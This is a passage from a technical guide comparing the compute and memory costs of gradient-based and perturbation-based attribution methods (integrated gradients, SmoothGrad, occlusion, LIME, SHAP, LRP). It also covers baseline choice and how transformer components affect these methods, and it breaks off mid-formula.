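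Replacing the convolutions with versions that discard their inputs reduced this only to 7.78 GiB, because each ReLU still stored the same values as its output. The backward pass through a ReLU requires only a record of which values were positive. When Bhatia and Dangel stored that instead, memory fell to 5.24 GiB with no loss of speed. For EfficientNetV2-L, another image classifier, their layers reduced memory from 26.8 to 18.6 GiB with batch normalisation in training mode, and to 10.5 GiB in evaluation mode. Later versions of PyTorch may behave differently, and measuring peak memory with and without frozen weights would show whether they do.

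### Batching examples and integration steps

A single small input leaves much of a GPU idle, so explaining many inputs together is faster. We stack them into a batch, add up their target outputs and run one backward pass from the sum. Each output depends only on its own example, so the other outputs add nothing to that example's gradient, even though a backward pass from f + g generally mixes the gradients of f and g. The code in *How to calculate Jacobians for a batch*, a PyTorch forum thread, relies on this independence and includes a comment to that effect.

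Summing the outputs of a batch and running one backward pass gives wrong gradients for individual examples when batch normalisation is in training mode. This operation subtracts the batch average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. With the subtraction alone, two examples with values 4 and 2 have an average of 3 and outputs of 1 and −1. The outputs add up to zero whatever the two values are, so the gradient of the sum is zero for both examples, even though raising the first value by 1 raises its own output by 0.5. In evaluation mode, the average is a fixed number saved from training, and each example gets the correct derivative of 1. In a real network, the later layers keep the gradients from cancelling completely. This makes the error harder to spot, because the map looks normal but partly describes the other images in the batch. A quick test is to compare an example's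 scores when it is explained alone and in a batch.

The points along the path that integrated gradients uses can also be batched. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, gives the number of inputs that pass through the model as the number of steps times the number of examples. Four images with 50 steps each make 200 inputs. If only 32 fit in memory, the software can process them in seven chunks and add up the results. Since the method only averages the gradients, chunking changes the result only through rounding. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, note that this in principle allows any number of steps on a GPU with fixed memory.

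The chunks can also go to different GPUs. In a test by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2,990 steps for one image took 41.6 seconds on one GPU and 15.1 seconds on eight. Eight GPUs were only 2.8 times as fast as one, so someone with many images to explain may do better to give each GPU its own images.

### Several outputs in one backward batch

When given several outputs of the same text, PyTorch's gradient function returns a weighted sum of their gradients. The user who started the forum thread *Why does the autograd.grad return the sum of gradients* had found that looping over the outputs was slow and that computing their gradients together took a lot of memory. PyTorch can compute the separate gradients together with an option that takes a batch of starting weights, one set per output, and propagates them all in a single call. The documentation calls this option experimental and warns of "performance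 cliffs".

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary batching instead. They copied a layer's values *B* times, ran the copies forward, and started the backward pass from a different target in each copy. For *n* targets, this takes *n*/*B* backward passes, rounded up. They used a modified backward pass to trace influence between the layers of language models, but the batching works equally well for plain gradients.

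Their timings for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on one A100 GPU show when packing helps:

| Text length | *B* = 1 | *B* = 4 | *B* = 8 | *B* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 s | 1.02 s | 0.77 s | 0.63 s |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 s | 3.08 s | 2.67 s | 3.45 s |

At 63 tokens, processing 16 targets together was 13 times as fast as processing them one at a time. At 1,508 tokens, the best speed-up was 2.3 times, and 16 targets were slower than 8, probably because a long text already keeps the GPU busy and extra copies just add to the queue. Memory rose almost in proportion to the number of targets processed together, *B*, from 89 MB to 1,290 MB for the longest text. The best *B* depends on the length of the text, and a short trial run will find it.

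### Obstacles in deployed systems

Companies usually serve their models with inference software, which omits training features, often including gradients, to generate text as quickly as possible. PyTorch's *Gradient Modes* describes an inference mode that runs faster because it skips the bookkeeping for gradients. An example in the forum thread *PyTorch `torch.no_grad` vs `torch.inference_mode`* shows that PyTorch raises an error if code later marks a value created in this mode as needing gradients.

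The older no-grad mode can fail without raising an error. In the same thread, the code computes y = x + 1 in no-grad mode, then marks y as requiring gradients and computes z = y + 1 normally. PyTorch accepts this, but a backward pass from z stops at y and never reaches x. Similarly, if the software fills a language model's cache of earlier tokens' keys and values without recording gradients, the backward pass cannot go through the cache to those tokens.

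The usual remedy is to save the generated text, load the same weights into ordinary PyTorch and run the whole text through in one forward pass. PyTorch may not reproduce the server's numbers exactly, particularly if the server uses compressed weights. Tan and colleagues report that logits can differ by up to about 0.5 between 8-bit and 16-bit inference. Partly for this reason, they analysed only cases where the logits of the two tokens they were comparing differed by more than 1. Anyone using a copy to explain a deployed model should first check that both give nearly the same logits for the tokens in question.

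Attribution can still work with *quantised* weights, which the software stores as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory. Integers cannot have gradients in PyTorch, but attribution doesn't need gradients for the weights. The layer only has to convert its weights back to floating point and multiply the incoming gradient by them. Rounding the activations is a bigger problem, because rounding is a step function and its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Software that offers a gradient commonly treats the rounding as if it left the value unchanged, so the resulting scores describe a smoothed version of the deployed model.

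A custom kernel has no gradient until someone writes its backward pass. For example, *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) describes an attention kernel that compares each token with only some blocks of the text. Its backward pass took three more kernels: one to prepare the inputs, one to recompute the attention scores and calculate the gradients, and one to convert the result to its final format. PyTorch's gradcheck function compares a hand-written backward pass with finite differences. PyTorch also raises an error if code has overwritten a value that the backward pass needs, which can happen in inference code that reuses memory.

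Low precision adds noise, because rounding a number to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by about 0.4%. Gradient × input adds up thousands of positive and negative products for each token, and when these nearly cancel, rounding errors can change the sign of the total. Computing the products and their sum in 32-bit precision takes little extra compute and avoids some of this error, but it does not remove errors already in the gradient.

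In formats with fewer bits, the backward pass may differentiate a slightly different function from the one the forward pass computed. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) runs attention with 4-bit numbers, which can take at most 16 values. Its backward pass rebuilds the attention weights from the same 4-bit queries and keys as the forward pass, instead of computing a separate 16-bit version. This design is meant to speed up training, but it also suits attribution because the gradient uses the attention weights that produced the output.

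Even at a fixed precision, two runs may give slightly different scores. FlashAttention's backward pass adds up the gradient for each query from many parts of the GPU in whatever order they finish, and the order affects the rounding. The *FlashAttention-4* blog post describes a deterministic mode that fixes the order and runs at about 85–90% of the normal speed. The slowdown is worth accepting when someone else has to reproduce an attribution exactly.

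Some models also make discrete choices during the forward pass. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Suppose the router scores expert 1 at 0.51 and expert 2 at 0.49, and the model uses only expert 1. A slight change to the token could switch it to expert 2 and change the output a lot, but the gradient measures only the effect of changes that leave expert 1 selected. The block attention in the 2025 paper has the same limitation, because a block that a token's query skips gets no gradient from that query.

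Sampling is the most common discrete choice. Fixing the generated text makes differentiation possible, but the gradient then misses the prompt's influence on which tokens were sampled. Suppose a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model writes "Paris" in its reasoning, and the final answer copies "Paris" from there. A gradient from the answer may give most of the credit to "Paris" in the reasoning and little to "Eiffel Tower". We need a second attribution, with the earlier "Paris" as its target, to trace the influence back to the prompt.

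## Comparing the cost with occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP run a model on altered copies of its input and need no backward pass. The computation they require depends mainly on the number of copies, which usually has to grow with the number of features. For the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the number of runs does not depend on the number of features.

### Runs per explanation

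The table below gives the number of runs for a 224 × 224 colour photograph and for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. In the photograph, a feature is either one of the 150,528 pixel values or one of 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A backward pass counts as one run because, for attribution, it takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Runs for *n* features | 150,528 pixel values | 196 patches | 1,000 tokens |
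|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion | *n* + 1 | 150,529 | 197 | 1,001 |
| LIME | chosen by the user | 150,529 or more | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP | 2*n* + 2,048 | 303,104 | 2,440 | 4,048 |
| Sampled Shapley values, 10 random orders | 10(2*n* + 1) | 3,010,570 | 3,930 | 20,010 |

On a GPU that runs the classifier 500 times a second, the plain gradient takes 4 milliseconds and integrated gradients take 0.2 seconds. Occluding every pixel value takes 5 minutes, and sampling Shapley values for all of them takes 1.7 hours. If the features are patches instead of pixel values, the slowest method in the table takes 8 seconds. With fewer than 99 features, occlusion takes fewer runs than integrated gradients with 50 steps.

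The LIME figures for patches and tokens are defaults from R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the manual for a version of LIME in the R programming language. LIME fits one coefficient per feature plus a constant, so with fewer than 150,529 copies, many linear models would fit the pixel data equally well. LIME would then need a further assumption, such as that most coefficients are zero. The R version largely avoids this by dividing an image into 50 pieces.

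The KernelSHAP figures are the default numbers of patterns of hidden features in SHAP, a Python library that implements the method. For each pattern, the library fills in the hidden features from every row of the background data and averages the outputs. The table assumes one background row; with 100 rows, the 2,440 patterns for the patches would require 244,000 runs. For larger problems, the documentation recommends using a single reference value or a summary of the data. Since version 0.47, the library keeps only ten features in the regression by default, so a user who wants a score for all 196 patches has to change that setting.

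For sampled Shapley values, the table follows the scheme described on an R-universe package page. The software removes the features one at a time in a random order until none are left, then adds them back one at a time. This takes 2*n* + 1 runs and measures each feature's effect twice. The package repeats this until the scores are precise enough, so ten orders is only an illustration.

Averaging over every possible order is feasible only for a handful of features. Captum's comparison matrix gives the number of runs as the number of features times its factorial, which is about 36 million for ten features. Most of those runs repeat earlier ones, because ten features can be present or absent in only 1,024 combinations. A program that stores the output for each combination can therefore compute exact Shapley values in 1,024 runs.

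### Running the copies in parallel

The altered copies don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process them in batches, and the batches can be split across several GPUs. Forward passes also don't have to store activations for a backward pass, which leaves memory for larger batches, and they can run on fast inference software that doesn't support gradients. RAPIDS, a collection of GPU software for data science, includes a version of KernelSHAP for tables. Gradient attribution also benefits from parallel hardware, and it takes less compute because it needs fewer runs.

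The difference may be hard to notice for a single image. Suppose a GPU processes a batch of 64 images in 0.1 seconds. Occluding the 196 patches of one image takes four batches, or 0.4 seconds. Occluding the patches of 64 images would take about 20 seconds, while the same GPU could compute plain gradients for all 64 in about 0.2 seconds, provided that their activations fit in memory.

Occlusion can save some computation in language models that process text from left to right. Replacing token 600 leaves the keys and values of the first 599 tokens unchanged, so the software can reuse them. Each run then processes about half the prompt on average, so 1,001 runs take about as much computation as 500 full ones. LIME saves much less this way because it hides tokens all over the prompt at once.

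### Measured times

In their 2020 test of the image classifier VGG19, Kokhlikyan and colleagues also timed feature ablation, a black-box method that replaces features with a baseline, as occlusion does. For one photograph, it took 140.4 seconds on one GPU, 38.4 on four and 22.0 on eight. Integrated gradients with 2,990 steps took 41.6 seconds on one GPU. Feature ablation therefore took 3.4 times as long as integrated gradients when both ran on one GPU, but 1.5 times as long when both ran on eight, so in this test feature ablation sped up more with extra GPUs.

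Integrated gradients normally takes less time than it did here, since 2,990 steps is about 60 times the usual number. At the same speed, 50 steps would have taken 0.7 seconds on one GPU. Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't report how they grouped the ablated features, but they probably didn't ablate all 150,528 values separately. That would have required more than 1,000 forward passes a second, while integrated gradients ran at 72 steps a second, each with a forward and a backward pass.

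*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) timed several methods on tabular data, using small neural networks with 20 input features. Explaining a test set of 1,000 rows took about 0.01 seconds with gradient × input, 2 seconds with integrated gradients (50 steps), 15 seconds with LIME (1,000 samples per row) and 33 seconds with SHAP. At these rates, explaining a million rows would take about 10 seconds with gradient × input, 33 minutes with integrated gradients, 4 hours with LIME and 9 hours with SHAP.

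Katakam measured SHAP with DeepExplainer, which compares each row with 200 background rows and passes the differences back through the network. This requires access to the network's internals, so the SHAP figure doesn't show how long a black-box method would take. Some of the other gaps in running time also reflect the software. Integrated gradients took about 200 times as long as gradient × input but needed only 50 times as many passes. Fixed overheads probably took up much of the time because the networks were so small.

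The slower methods weren't consistently more accurate. Katakam generated the data from known formulas, and so could compare each method's ranking of the features with a correct one. On a linear task, the average rank correlation with the correct ranking was 0.70 for LIME and 0.52 for gradient × input. On a task where features interact, it was 0.23 for LIME and 0.43 for gradient × input. But for the nonlinear tasks, Katakam defined the correct scores as gradient × input on the true formula, which favours gradient methods. DeepExplainer did better than gradient × input on all three tasks.

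Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, provide timings for large language models. They asked two models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and measured the average time per explanation on a single GPU:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 s | 0.32 s |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 s | 0.81 s |
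| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 s | 9.05 s |
| ReAGent | 17.5 s | 18.7 s |
| Value Zeroing | 45.2 s | 47.8 s |

Reading the attention weights needs only a forward pass. On Llama, computing the plain gradient took twice as long, as we would expect if a backward pass for attribution takes about as long as a forward pass.

ReAGent is the only model-agnostic method in the table. It replaces words with alternatives from a smaller language model and records how the output changes. It took 28 times as long as the plain gradient on Llama, even though Huang and Chan had reduced its number of trials to save time. When they deleted words in order of their scores and recorded how often the classification flipped, ReAGent did little better than random scores on Llama (0.237 against 0.231). Reducing the trials may have made its scores too noisy to be useful. Value Zeroing also reruns the model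 after making a change, but it makes the change inside the network, so it needs the same access as a gradient method.

### Two routes to the same explanation

Gradient and black-box methods can also compute the same quantity with different amounts of computation. SmoothGrad, a gradient method, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) compared it with a variant of LIME they call C-LIME (continuous LIME). C-LIME runs the model on noisy copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs. They proved that with enough copies, both methods give the same scores if they use the same Gaussian noise.

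When the noise has the same variance σ² for every feature and is independent between features, the shared score for feature *i* is

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input. This is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. For example, take f = x³ at x = 1 with a noise variance of 1. The plain gradient is 3. SmoothGrad averages 3a² over the noisy copies, and since a² averages 2, the result is 6. For C-LIME, write a as 1 + e, where e is the noise. The output is then 1 + 3e + 3e² + e³. Its covariance with e is 3 from the second term, 0 from the third and 3 from the last, so C-LIME also gives 6.

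For each copy of the input, SmoothGrad runs a forward and a backward pass and gets a derivative for every feature, while C-LIME runs one forward pass and gets a single output. If the model is exactly linear, one gradient is enough, but a regression on *d* features needs *d* + 1 outputs. Agarwal and colleagues derived how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. The number grows with ln *d* for SmoothGrad and with *d* ln *d* for C-LIME, so C-LIME's disadvantage grows in proportion to *d*.

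In the experiments, the two methods agreed closely after only about 100 samples, far fewer than these guarantees require. But the data had between 2 and 15 features, and the models were small networks with ten units per hidden layer. The results are weak evidence about images with thousands of features, where a regression with only 100 samples would have more unknowns than data points.

The equivalence also doesn't extend to LIME as people normally use it on images and text. C-LIME doesn't hide pieces of the input, weight the copies or limit the number of nonzero coefficients. It needs inputs that can change by small amounts, so a user who can only send text to a language model cannot apply it to the tokens.

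### Making model-agnostic methods cheaper

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to use fewer, larger features. If a 1,000-token prompt has 40 sentences, occluding each sentence in turn takes 41 runs, compared with 1,001 for each token. *ContextCite*, a 2024 method, fits a sparse linear model to a language model's outputs on prompts with parts removed. According to *TokenShapley* (2025), people mainly use it on sentences because fitting such a model for individual tokens takes a lot of compute. However, a sentence-level score doesn't show which word mattered.

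Learned explainers do most of their computation in advance. FastSHAP, for example, trains a second neural network to predict the Shapley values of a model's features. The training requires many runs of the original model on masked inputs, but afterwards each explanation takes one forward pass through the second network. If the training took 10 million runs, FastSHAP would need fewer runs in total than KernelSHAP on 196 patches after about 4,100 photographs. The predictions may be poor for inputs unlike those in the training data, and the explainer needs retraining when the model changes.

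Decision trees allow exact Shapley values without sampling, because the output at each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. In a tree of depth 6, a path tests at most six features, so at most 64 combinations of present and absent features matter, even if the table has hundreds of columns. The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values, so this also works for large ensembles. Documentation on Tessl, a site for software developers, lists a GPU version of SHAP's tree explainer and marks it as experimental. Gradients are useless for trees, so these methods are the natural choice for them.

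A language model's output often depends on relatively few features and combinations of features. *SPEX* (2025) uses this fact to search for those combinations without testing all of them. With 100 features, there are about 79 million combinations of up to five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They observed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Their method runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict its outputs and reads the important combinations from the trees.

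ProxySPEX uses about 2,000 runs for 100 features, close to KernelSHAP's default of 2,248, and also finds how features interact. It can detect, for example, that "not" and "good" have a joint effect that neither has alone. In tests with four masking budgets, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* runs for *n* features. For 1,000 tokens, this would be about 20,000 to 80,000 runs, so grouping still matters on long prompts. ProxySPEX was about 3 times as fast as SPEX on a small text classifier and 5 times as fast on a larger image and text model. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in runs because training the trees also takes time.

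### Choosing between the two families

A gradient method is the sensible first choice if the weights are available and the path from features to output is differentiable, especially with more than about 100 features or many inputs to explain. A model-agnostic method is better in a few situations.

Occlusion can be expensive when the model is available only through an API, because the user pays for every run. Occluding each token of a 1,000-token prompt means sending about a million tokens. If the API returns text without probabilities, the user also has to sample several answers for each prompt to estimate how likely an answer is. With 20 samples each, the original prompt and its 1,000 altered versions require 20,020 runs. If the prompt has 40 sentences, occluding one sentence at a time requires 41 prompts and 820 runs.

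An open model can sometimes stand in for the closed one. *Tokengeist* (2026) used the attention weights of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to trace statements in conversations back to their sources, and closed models had generated some of those conversations. This helps find where a statement came from, but the scores describe how the open model processes the text, and the closed model may have relied on something else.

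Another reason to use a perturbation method is that some systems include a step that cannot be differentiated. Suppose a system searches a database for three documents and a language model answers a question from them. A gradient can score the words in the three documents, but it cannot show how the question affected which documents the search returned. A perturbation method can include that effect because it changes the question and reruns the whole system.

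Model-agnostic methods are also practical when there are few features. For a table with 20 columns, occlusion takes 21 runs, about a fifth of the computation for integrated gradients with 50 steps.

Finally, the user may want to know how the output would change if a feature were absent. Ancona and colleagues point out that removing the feature measures this directly, while scores from a backward pass are hard to relate to any particular change in output. The user still has to decide which features to remove together. If two sentences in a prompt both give a patient's age, removing either one may change nothing, and only removing both would show that the answer depends on the age.

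The two approaches can often be combined by scoring all features with gradients and then occluding only the highest-scoring ones. For a 1,000-token prompt, a plain gradient followed by 30 occlusions takes about 33 runs instead of 1,001. Researchers use the same strategy for parts of a model, and *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) estimates that testing only the top 3% of candidates takes 175 GPU hours rather than 5,824. This strategy can miss important features that have small gradients. Occluding a random sample of the low-scoring features helps estimate how often this happens.

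## Choosing among the gradient methods

The plain gradient can be zero for a feature that has a large effect on the output. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this *saturation*. It also happens in image classifiers. If a dog's face and body are each enough to bring the "dog" score close to its maximum, a slight change to either one barely affects the score, so both get gradients near zero.

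The other common problem is noise. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) attributes the speckled look of many heat maps to *gradient shattering*, where a deep network's gradients change erratically between nearby inputs.

Some methods deal with these problems by averaging gradients over many inputs, which takes more passes. Others change the backward pass and still need only one, but they rely on approximations that don't suit every network.

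### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients. If x is the input and x′ the baseline, the score for feature *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average of the derivative along the straight line from baseline to input. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is therefore 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in the input, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the full change in the output.

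The scores always account for the full change. To see why, let g(α) be the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′), so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. Gradient × input lacks it, which is why its scores for f = ab added up to 20 when the output was 10. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature 5 in that example, the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. For f = a²b at a = b = 1, integrated gradients gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

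Software approximates the integral with a finite number of points, and we can use completeness to check whether there are enough. We add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), which takes one extra forward pass at the baseline. Achtibat and colleagues write the approximation with points at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. In the saturation example, this gives a total of 0.8 with 10 steps, 0.9 with 20 and 0.98 with 100. Moving each point to the middle of its segment gives exactly 1 with 10 steps.

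A large gap usually means the output changes abruptly somewhere along the line. If a probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 within 2% of the line, 20 evenly spaced points can all miss the jump, and the scores then add up to almost zero. It is reasonable to start with 50 steps and keep doubling until the gap is no more than a few percent of the difference in output. A small gap doesn't guarantee that every score is accurate, because errors of +0.3 in one feature and −0.3 in another cancel out. Comparing the scores from the last two runs feature by feature will expose such errors.

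*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also justified the method with axioms. The *sensitivity* axiom requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The saturation example shows that the plain gradient violates this axiom. The *implementation invariance* axiom requires networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are therefore weak evidence that a straight line is the best path, and they leave the choice of baseline to the user.

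### Choosing a baseline

The baseline can change the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = 2 · income − 3 · debt, both in thousands of dollars, and an applicant has income 40 and debt 10. With a baseline of zero, income gets 80 and debt gets −30. If the baseline is an average applicant with income 50 and debt 20, income gets −20 and debt gets 30. Both attributions are correct. The first compares the applicant with someone who has no income and no debt, and the second with the average applicant, which is probably the comparison the applicant cares about.

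For images and text, the natural baseline is less obvious. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image or an embedding of zeros. It notes that most networks have some baseline with a prediction near zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output. But a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, as gradient × input does. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that users normally have no correct attribution against which to tune the baseline.

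The meaning of a baseline can also change with the data format. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights, outputs and plain gradients, but gradient × input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps for each.

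For example, if f = 3p for a pixel of brightness p, gradient × input gives 3 to a white pixel (p = 1) and 0 to a black one (p = 0). After the shift, the stored value is q = p − 1 and the function is 3q + 3. White is now stored as 0 and scores 0, while black is stored as −1 and scores −3. Integrated gradients with a black baseline still gives the white pixel 3 · (0 − (−1)) = 3. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed that a black baseline produced identical maps before and after the shift.

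They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases. The pattern appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every baseline they tried, including the black one. They also designed a shift to make the gradient × input map of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat.

These failures occur because the baseline didn't shift along with the input. If both shift by the same amount, x − x′ and the gradients along the line stay the same, and so does the integrated gradients result. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a more general version of this property, *affine scale invariance*, which also covers stretching. It is safest to choose an actual image as the baseline and preprocess it the same way as the input. For example, many image pipelines subtract the average colour, so a baseline of zeros inserted after that step is a plain image in the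 average colour rather than a black one.

### Expected gradients and SmoothGrad

*Expected gradients* averages integrated gradients over many baselines, which usually come from the training data. For each sample, the software picks a random baseline x′ and a random α, and computes

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)

The score is the average over all samples. Each sample uses a single point on a single line, so 200 samples take 200 forward and backward passes, even if they use 200 different baselines. Captum's version, GradientSHAP, also adds noise to the input.

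Apart from sampling error, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. In the saturation example, suppose half the baselines are 0 and half are 4. Integrated gradients gives 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the expected gradient is 0.5. This matches f(x) minus the average baseline output, which is 1 − 0.5. The user has to choose a set of background data instead of a single baseline. For example, a lender that wants to explain a rejection could draw baselines only from applicants it approved.

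*SmoothGrad* averages the plain gradient over *m* noisy copies of the input, mainly to reduce noise in the gradient. It helps with saturation only if the noise moves some copies into the region where the output still changes. At x = 2 in the example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.02, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.16. SmoothGrad has no baseline, and its scores measure sensitivity near the input, so their total has no particular meaning. It can also average another method's scores, but in tests by Kindermans and colleagues, it then had the same weakness to input shifts as that method.

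### Changing the backward pass

The remaining methods run the network forward as usual but send something other than the true gradient backward. *Guided backpropagation* changes only the rule for ReLU. The ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative, and guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient is negative. The resulting maps are sharper, but they omit anything that lowers the output, and they can highlight features that have no effect. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but at x = 1 guided backpropagation blocks the −1 that arrives at the second ReLU and gives x a gradient of 1. Guided backpropagation's maps also change little when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, so the method is a poor choice for explaining a model.

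*Grad-CAM* is for convolutional image classifiers. Each channel *k* of a convolutional layer produces a grid of values Aₖ, which are high where the image contains a certain pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get a weight wₖ, and the score at each position is

max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Suppose two channels have weights of 2 and −1. A position where the channels have values of 3 and 1 scores 5, and a position where they have values of 1 and 4 scores −2, which becomes 0. The user chooses the layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the backward pass can stop there. In a typical classifier of 224 × 224 pixel photographs, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid, so the map shows roughly where the evidence is but not its outline.

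*DeepLIFT* repairs saturation in a single backward pass. It runs the network forward on both the input and the baseline and records the value z that enters each nonlinear function h in the two runs. The backward pass then uses the average slope between the two values instead of the slope at the input:

(h(z) − h(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the value from the baseline run. In the saturation example, the ReLU receives 1 − x, which is 1 at the baseline and −1 at the input. Its output falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying by the two minus signs in the formula for f and by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients.

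Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, especially for simple models. The approximation fails when a network multiplies two values that both depend on the input. Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which outputs 1 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT in their formulation gives 1 to each feature, for a total of 2, while integrated gradients gives 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. This matters for language models because attention multiplies values in this way.

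*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, passes back shares of the output rather than slopes. The shares are called relevance. The chosen output starts with relevance equal to its own value, and each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit *j*, including its bias. If two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 10 and no bias, they get 12 and −2. If the unit also has a bias of 5, the inputs get 6 and −1, and the bias keeps the other 5. Software adds a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so this version has the name ε-LRP. An activation function passes its relevance back unchanged.

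### When the methods give the same scores

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP is gradient × input with each activation function's slope replaced by its output divided by its input, h(z)/z. For ReLU, this ratio is the same as the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. So if a network's only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, ε-LRP is the same as gradient × input (ignoring ε) and doesn't fix saturation. In the saturation example, x gets no relevance and the constant 1 in the formula gets all of it.

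They also proved that ε-LRP matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero for an input of zero. If those functions are all ReLUs, integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same scores. Halving the input to such a network halves every value inside it, so the same ReLUs stay active and the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. All four methods then produce the same map, so their agreement is not evidence that the map is right.

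For other activation functions, the ratio h(z)/z can be much larger than the slope. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, because a few features received nearly all of the relevance.

### Why transformers need special rules

Normalisation, softmax and multiplication in transformers interfere with these methods. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient explanations are unreliable for transformers.

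**Normalisation** rescales a vector to a standard size. For simplicity, suppose it divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and we want to explain the first entry of the result, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by the input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0. The total is always zero because scaling the vector up or down doesn't change the result. Language models normalise just before they compute the logits, so gradient × input on the values entering that last step adds up to about zero, whatever the logit is. *XAI for Transformers* proposed treating the divisor as a constant. The first entry then gets 3/5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.

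**Softmax** turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output isn't zero when its inputs are zero. For example, two scores of 0 give weights of 0.5 each. LRP divides output by input for activation functions, and doing the same for softmax gives enormous ratios when scores are close to zero.

**Multiplication** makes gradient × input count the same amount twice, as it did for f = ab. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and many language models also have a gate in each layer that multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

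*XAI for Transformers* treats attention weights as constants too, which handles both softmax and the products involving those weights. All the relevance then goes to the values. This preserves the total relevance, but a word gets no credit for directing attention. For example, in the prompt "Anna came first, then Ben. The second name is", the word "second" may matter mainly because it makes the model attend to "Ben".

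Achtibat and colleagues designed *AttnLRP* to include that effect. It keeps the constant divisor for normalisation and splits the relevance of every product equally between the two factors. For softmax, it uses a linear approximation at the current input. If the attention scores are xᵢ, the weights are sᵢ and the weights' relevances are Rᵢ, the relevance of score *i* is

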